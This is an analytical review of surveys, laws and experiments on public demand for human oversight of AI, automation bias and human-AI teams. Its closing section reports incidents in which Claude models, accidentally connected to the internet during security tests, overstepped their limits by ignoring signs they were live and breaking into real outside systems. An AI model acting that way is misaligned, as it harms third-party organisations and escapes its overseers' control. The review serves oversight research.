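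In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) asked 2,357 US adults to rate ten occupations each from a list of 940, which gave 23,570 ratings. Participants first said whether AI, given what it can do now, should assist workers with the core tasks of a job or take those tasks over completely. They then answered again, imagining that AI could outperform humans at those tasks "at a much lower cost" (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026, *Morally Repugnant AI?*).

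A majority of participants supported automation in 30% of the occupations with current AI, and in 58% if AI were better and cheaper. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the sense that using AI in a job is inherently wrong. Participants responded to seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". The researchers averaged the responses on a 1-to-7 scale and classed an occupation as repugnant to automate if the 95% confidence interval for its average was entirely above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations met that standard.

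The 58% presumably includes the 30%, since few people would stop supporting the automation of a job because AI had become better at it. Repugnance is measured on a separate scale, so the 12% could in principle include jobs that a majority would automate. If it does not, the 940 occupations divide as follows.

| Occupations | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Majority supports automation with current AI | 30% | 282 |
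| Majority supports it only if AI is better and much cheaper | 28% | 266 |
| No majority even then, morally repugnant | 12% | 113 |
| No majority even then, not classed as repugnant | 30% | 279 |

The last group of jobs is more than twice as large as the repugnant group, and it would be larger still if any of the repugnant jobs also had majority support. Some people may object on principle to AI doing these jobs while others don't. They may be thinking about what would happen to the workers, which the question leaves out. Or they may not believe that AI could outperform a human in the job, even though the researchers asked them to imagine that it could.

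The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* quotes Friis and Riley's conclusion that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, but the figures above support a weaker claim. Of the 658 occupations that lack majority support for automation now, 266 (40%) would gain it if AI were better and cheaper. Support may also rise in many of the other 392 without reaching 50%, so counting occupations doesn't measure how much of the resistance would fade.

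Each occupation had only about 25 raters, which is enough to tell clergy from file clerks but not to classify jobs on which opinion is closely divided. If exactly half of the public supports automating a job, the share among 25 raters will often be as low as 40% or as high as 60%. The 12% figure also depends on the number of raters. Suppose responses about a job have an invented but plausible standard deviation of 1.8 points. With 25 raters, the average must be above about 4.7 for the whole confidence interval to lie above 4. With 400 raters, an average of 4.2 would be enough, so more jobs would count as repugnant.

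Athletes (5.52), administrative law judges (5.62), couples and family therapists (5.64), childcare workers (5.86) and clergy (5.91) are among the jobs with very high repugnance scores. Most of these fit familiar beliefs about AI's limits. Someone who thinks AI cannot care about anyone has a reason to keep it away from children and troubled couples, and someone who thinks it cannot tell right from wrong has a reason to oppose AI judges. Athletes are an exception, because the point of a race is to see what people can do, however fast a machine can go. Biostatisticians scored only 2.54, close to file clerks at 2.17, so the public is not simply protecting skilled work.

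Friis and Riley point out that public resistance to AI could reinforce economic and racial inequality, while somewhat reducing inequality between men and women. This is because the occupations the public wants to protect from AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many White and female workers.

Someone who supports automating a job may still want oversight, such as an inspector to check the files after AI replaces the file clerks. Asking about whole occupations also misses the distinctions people make between tasks within a job. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they used generative AI for. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because that "wouldn't be my contribution".

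### What would reverse a judgment

Friis and Riley's 58% is compatible with the moralization study described earlier, in which most opponents of a use said they would still oppose it if it had great benefits. Friis and Riley classified occupations by the views of the whole public, while the moralization study looked only at people who opposed a particular use. Suppose 45% of people support automating a job and 55% oppose it. If 60% of the opponents would never change their minds, they make up 33% of the public. The other 22% change their minds when AI is better and cheaper, so support rises from 45% to 67%, even though most of the original opponents still oppose automating the job. The remaining opponents could still matter politically, because people with a firm conviction may campaign harder than a larger group with a mild preference.

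For *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) described AI systems to 197 people, asked whether anyone should develop each one and why, and let them name what would change their answer. About half read about systems that would replace workers, and the rest about systems for personal health. By my calculation from the average ratings, about 38% supported developing an AI elementary school teacher, 52% an AI lawyer and 83% an AI IT support specialist.

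When people said what would change their minds, 53% of the answers mentioned how well the system worked, 40% how people would use it and 36% its effects on society. Some answers mentioned more than one of these. Only 7% named no such condition, for example because nothing would change the participant's mind. Some conditions were demands for oversight. For example, one participant would accept an AI that assesses eligibility for government benefits if it only read and screened applications and did not make the decisions. That condition is much more specific than "human control", and a legislator could write it into law.

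The 7% is very different from the moralization result, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. Mun and colleagues asked participants to complete a sentence about when the system should or should not be developed, which encourages them to think of a condition. The moralization researchers' question instead let opponents say they would stay opposed. The 7% also includes supporters, who said what would turn them against a system. Objections in principle were most common for the school teacher, appearing in 30% of explanations, and people who raised them were more likely to oppose a system.

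Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to predict which uses people will accept. Each of 589 US adults judged 12 uses from a list of 100. Participants ticked whether a use was risky, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it benefited someone or reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The average ratings ran from 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. Participants also found it fairly acceptable (5.24) for an organization to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing, so most seem to want humans to keep the ability to shut AI down even then.

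The five qualities together predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70%, which suggests that people can reject a use they consider safe and helpful if it strikes them as dishonest or unnatural. But in a German study by Brauner and colleagues, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, perceived risk and benefit accounted for nearly all of the differences in how people valued 71 AI scenarios, and benefits mattered more than risks. The German participants mostly judged what AI might do or bring about, whereas the Americans judged what people do with it.

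The 91% makes opinion look more predictable than it is because it concerns averages, and only 37% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses. People may also tick "risky" and "dishonest" because they already dislike a use. To remove this effect, Eriksson and colleagues measured each quality by averaging the views of people who accepted the use and people who rejected it. The five qualities then predicted 47% of the variation.

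The results give a rough idea of how much putting a responsible human in charge might make AI uses more acceptable. For uses by organizations, if the share of people who think a use reduces accountability fell from 60% to 20%, its predicted rating would rise by 0.4 points (0.99 × 0.4). The same fall in the share who find it unnatural would raise the predicted rating by about one point (2.62 × 0.4). If these associations are causal, putting a named person in charge would make many uses somewhat more acceptable but do little for someone who objects that the use is unnatural.

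Both of these American studies recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take surveys. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,510 Prolific users as well as to their census-matched sample. The Prolific users had more experience with AI, saw less risk in it and were less likely to support a ban on sentient AI (57%, compared with 66%). The general public may therefore accept fewer uses of AI than Mun, Eriksson and their colleagues found.

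*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), an experiment registered in May 2026, is designed to measure how much better AI has to be before people accept it. About 1,500 US adults are due to choose between the present system and one that uses either autonomous weapons or AI judges. For some participants the AI acts alone, and for others a human can authorize or override each decision. The researchers will raise the AI's advantage in steps from 1% to as much as 100% and record when each person switches, if ever. Participants can also give up some or all of a 75-cent bonus to change a donation to a group that campaigns against such uses of AI, so acting on a strong opinion costs them money. If far fewer people refuse at every step when a human can override the AI, that would show that human control can satisfy some objections that better performance cannot.

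### Whether demand follows beliefs about AI's limits

To find out whether people's demand for oversight depends on what they believe AI cannot do, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) came close in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using data from the 2023 AIMS survey. People who saw more risk in AI, and people who trusted the government more, were more likely to support both slowing AI down and banning some kinds of it. People who trusted AI companies or AI systems were less likely to.

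Bullock and colleagues tested the effects of trust and perceived risk, not of beliefs about whether AI can feel, understand or act unprompted. Trust in AI systems comes closest to a belief about what AI cannot do, but people may distrust a system because it makes mistakes or because it is powerful. Some of the policies also have little to do with AI's mental capacities. The strong measures included a ban on data centers (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

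The AIMS surveys also track one belief about AI's mind alongside a related demand.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think some current AI is sentient | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 62% | 66% |

Support for the ban rose while the belief hardly changed, though the rise is uncertain because *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives 70% for 2023, a year in which Sentience Institute ran two surveys. Either way, far more people support the ban than think sentient AI exists. In 2024, 35% said that it was possible, 25% said it was not and 40% were unsure. Unless a great many people had no opinion on the ban, some of its supporters probably doubted that there would ever be anything to ban. They could consistently support it anyway, because they would lose nothing if sentient AI never existed and the ban would protect them if it did.

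Other beliefs about AI's mind may matter more. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to see more of a mind in AI and to expect more harm from it. It also reports that they strongly supported regulation. But the first two findings are changes in averages, so the people who came to see more of a mind in AI may not be the same people who came to expect more harm.

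Much of the demand for oversight seems to come from beliefs about people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who believes AI only follows instructions can still want strict rules because they worry about who will give those instructions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry AI will act on its own to harm people. The two results are compatible because people can worry about both, and the Quinnipiac pollsters asked only which concerned them more.

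Fear for jobs is another source of support for restrictions. In the March CBS News survey, people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it. People who expect AI to take jobs usually think it is capable, so this fits the "too capable" route, though employers may also replace workers with an AI that is worse but cheaper. *What is Work For?* (2026), which covers workers in the UK and the US, found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. But workers in both countries thought AI was worse for society than for themselves, so people probably do not support restrictions only to protect their own jobs.

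### When AI beats expectations

Experiments that tell people something about AI and then ask about rules are better evidence of what causes demand for oversight. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. This is evidence that information about AI's effects can change what some people demand. It is weaker evidence that beliefs about AI's abilities do so, because participants may have reacted to the prospect of unemployment rather than to the idea that a machine could do the work.

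In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) studied whether managers hold back the adoption of AI. They randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the US and the UK to watch a video about AI's productivity benefits, a video about its potential to displace workers, or a placebo. Researchers could adapt this design by showing the public a video of recent AI achievements and asking which rules should apply.

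Past forecasts suggest that many people would learn something from such a video. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI models reached 94% by September.

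The public underestimated progress, although AIMS respondents have expected general intelligence and even superintelligence within two to five years. People can use a word like "superintelligence" loosely, expect it soon, and still be surprised by what AI can do in mathematics. Some of their forecasts may also be impossible to score, such as the 2023 median forecast that sentient AI would arrive within five years.

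If people wanted oversight mainly because they thought AI was too limited, faster progress than they expected should have weakened the demand. There is little sign that it did. Among people with a view, the share who thought AI was developing too fast was, if anything, slightly higher in 2026 than in 2023. The "too capable" route predicts this result, but so do other explanations. The Quinnipiac poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents, and people may have been reacting to those, to news about jobs or to the companies themselves. Many people may not have noticed the progress, since ratings of language models' cognitive abilities fell slightly between late 2024 and August 2025. These polls also predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

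## Laws and working practice: oversight built on assumed limits

Several laws already require some of the human control that people ask for in polls. Legislators who require a human presumably expect that person to supply something the machine lacks, perhaps accuracy, judgment, care or accountability. They can be wrong that the machine lacks it or that the person will supply it.

### What three laws assume

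Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a person has explicitly agreed to the decision, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. Recital 71, in the preamble, gives the examples of online credit refusals and online recruiting "without any human intervention".

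Neither Article 22 nor the recital states that machines cannot understand people or judge their circumstances. The recital warns of discriminatory effects, but human decisions can have those too. The rule is consistent with the belief that machines lack judgment, but its text doesn't show that this belief led to it. Article 22 is based on Article 15 of a 1995 directive, so it did not start as a response to today's AI.

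Regulators have since been more explicit. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, wrote that automated systems "cannot fully substitute for human judgment" because some decisions, such as those in court, depend on ethics, social context and long-term consequences as well as probabilities. This "cannot" is as ambiguous as the ones in the medical interviews. The claim is true of a tool that only estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. But a language model can discuss the ethics and social context of a case at length, so applying the claim to it requires a different justification, perhaps that its reasoning is unreliable or that no machine has the right to decide.

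The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of data protection authorities, made a narrower, testable claim. It warned that unless people design automated systems carefully, the resulting decisions will repeat past biases or be based on past conditions that may no longer hold. Both statements came years after the GDPR, so they show how regulators justify human oversight now, but not why legislators adopted Article 22.

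Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It does not apply yet, so nobody can say how well it works. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will start on December 2, 2027 for one group of systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and was originally due to comply by August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review.

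Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which called human oversight "strictly necessary" to reduce AI's risks to safety and fundamental rights. Because this claim is about danger in general, the oversight rule is consistent with both the belief that AI is too limited and the belief that it is too capable.

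Illinois went further in August 2025 with the General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions, or produce treatment plans that they have not reviewed and approved. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

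The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Its text contains no finding that AI cannot feel or understand, and its definition of therapeutic communication includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy". Stopping AI from offering clients empathy would be pointless unless AI could do so in some sense, at least by producing the words.

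Representative Barbara Hernandez, who supported the bill, also focused on qualifications. In a statement from the Illinois House Democrats (2025), she compared the situation in mental health care to having stomach pain diagnosed by someone who pretended to have medical training, or by "some chatbot imitating a real doctor". She objected to the pretense, which would be wrong however capable the chatbot was.

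The Act's exemption for peer support comes closer to reflecting a belief about inner experience. It lets people with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction offer support without a license. A chatbot has no recovery of its own to draw on, so the exemption fits the belief that AI cannot share what a person has been through, though legislators may simply have wanted to leave support groups alone. The ban on detecting emotions is just as hard to interpret. Someone could support it because they think AI detects emotions badly, or because they think it detects them well enough to be intrusive.

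### Whether people can catch the mistakes

Green's 2022 review in a law journal examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement, which none of the seven defined precisely. Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require.

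People erred both by trusting algorithms too much and by overriding them too often. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the US often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. There was also some evidence in favor of oversight. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

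One reason for the failures is that an agency typically adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

Some of these failures are examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

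*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Even very experienced radiologists therefore corrected fewer than half of the supposed AI's errors.

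A trial in the summer of 2025 tested whether training solves the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the recommendations unchanged and averaged 84.9%. The researchers planted errors in the other half's recommendations for three of the six cases, and that group averaged 73.3%. If both groups scored the same on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 percentage points.

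Both experiments compared good advice with bad advice, so they do not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and half of the written cases, much more often than a hospital should accept from a real product. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but reviewers might also be less alert to them.

Doctors do not always follow AI, though. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a chatbot's assessments made no detectable difference to doctors' notes on diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is evidence against doctors copying whatever an AI gives them. It is weaker evidence that they check its output carefully, because doctors who ignored the assessments could have written the same notes.

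Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to a language model and others only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

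### Pairs compared with the better partner

How well people and AI seem to perform together in experiments depends on what researchers compare them with. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

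Results depended most on whether the human or the AI was better at the task alone. Pairs outperformed the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of these systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most oversight rules work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

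In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 26, 2026. Human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) and worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (by 0.35). The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 results. Most of the experiments never tested the AI alone, although a legislator needs that comparison when deciding whether to add a human to a system that could run without one.

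AI agents did nearly all the work for the new analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the figures. The researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages, so some errors may remain. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so it provides little evidence about reviewers working with the models of late 2026. If the earlier pattern holds, stronger models will help people more, but there will also be more tasks on which a human with the final say makes the result worse.

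These comparisons slightly understate the value of pairing staff with AI, because an organization often doesn't know in advance which is better at a task. Using both protects it from relying entirely on the worse one. That argument no longer applies once the organization has tested them separately.

### How a reviewer can lower accuracy

One experiment in the 2024 analysis asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. Suppose the AI judges 1,000 reviews, 730 correctly and 270 incorrectly, and a person then checks its answers and overrides 200 of them. The published totals do not show how many overrides people made or how many were right, so the split in this table is invented to match the 69%.

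| | AI was right (730) | AI was wrong (270) |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps the AI's answer | 610 stay right | 190 stay wrong |
| Person overrides it | 120 become wrong | 80 become right |

The final number of correct answers is:

730 + 80 − 120 = 690

This person has some skill at finding errors. The AI was wrong in 40% of the cases she overrode, compared with 27% of all cases. She still lowered accuracy, because with only two possible answers, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. She might also think well of her own work, since she can point to 80 mistakes she corrected.

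A better AI makes her task harder. Suppose it gets 950 right and 50 wrong, and she still corrects about 30% of its errors and spoils about 16% of its correct answers. She fixes 15 and spoils about 156, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 81%. A sensible reviewer would override a better system less often, but to avoid lowering accuracy she could spoil no more than 15 of its 950 correct answers, or fewer than 2%.

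The same arrangement can work very well on a task where people have more skill. In the same research, the AI alone classified 73% of bird pictures correctly, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%.

Some errors also do more harm than others. The reviewer in the first hotel example spoils 1.5 correct answers for every error she fixes, so she would still be worth having if each error she fixed were more than 1.5 times as harmful as each one she introduced. That could be true of a reviewer who kept innocent defendants out of jail, but the evidence on American judges suggests that their overrides can put more people in jail.

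A more promising design is to give the human and the AI different parts of the job. In the new analysis, pairs that divided the work did better than pairs that did not, whether measured against humans alone or against the better of the human and the AI working alone. This was an exploratory finding, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Whoever divides the work also needs test results for each part, because the learning experiments showed that people often guess wrong about where an AI will fail.

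### Accountability, appeal and dignity

Someone may accept every figure above and still want a human to decide. A woman whose application for benefits has been rejected may want to explain her situation to a person who can understand it, hear the reasons and know who is responsible. Accuracy figures do not measure any of this. The GDPR's rights to give one's point of view and contest a decision would be worth having even if appeals made decisions no more accurate on average, just as a defendant should have a hearing even when the evidence is overwhelming.

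But these reasons support only some kinds of human involvement. Someone who approves a hundred automated refusals an hour is not listening to anyone's case. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines stating that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If a person routinely applies automated results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

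Human overseers who are sincere and understand people's circumstances can still lack the power to help them. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to standardize grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group existed, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

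Requiring a human reviewer can even weaken accountability. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the technology companies also blamed the people who used the match. The investigators had made a serious mistake, but the chief had chosen to use a system that, by his own account, was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that human oversight policies encourage this shift of blame from the people who choose and build a system to the staff who operate it.

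Green would instead require a government agency to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would put responsibility on the people with the most control over the system, but the woman with the failed application would still have no one to talk to. She would also need a right of appeal to a person with the time and authority to change the decision.

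Accountability doesn't always require a human to make each decision. Legislators can make a company pay for its system's mistakes whether or not an employee approved them. Illinois combines the two approaches by holding a licensed professional who uses AI to support therapy fully responsible for what the AI produces.

### When AI does more than it is told

The rules above mostly guard against what a machine lacks. Overseers can also go wrong by assuming that a machine lacks initiative, and so will stay within its instructions and wait for help when it meets something new. Common mistakes about oversight, according to the EDPS, include assuming that automated systems will operate only in the conditions their designers planned for and that they will hand control to a human in unusual cases. A system hands over control only if somebody has built in a way for it to recognize such cases and stop.

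In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic concluded that the models disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions and no goals beyond their assigned tasks.

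The models were therefore pursuing the tasks that people had set, although nobody had intended them to attack real organizations. A person who believes that AI cannot act unprompted might check the instructions carefully and then see no need to watch what the AI does next. Overseers could also make mistakes if they assume that an AI that breaks into other systems must have developed its own goals. They might look for signs of rebellion and miss a model that was pursuing its assigned task too persistently.

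Human review of a final decision, the kind of oversight Article 22 brings to mind, is also badly suited to this problem. The runs in these incidents lasted ten hours or more, and the harm came from steps along the way. Overseers need to limit what a system can reach and stop it while it is working. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation does not depend on overseers being right about why a system might go too far.
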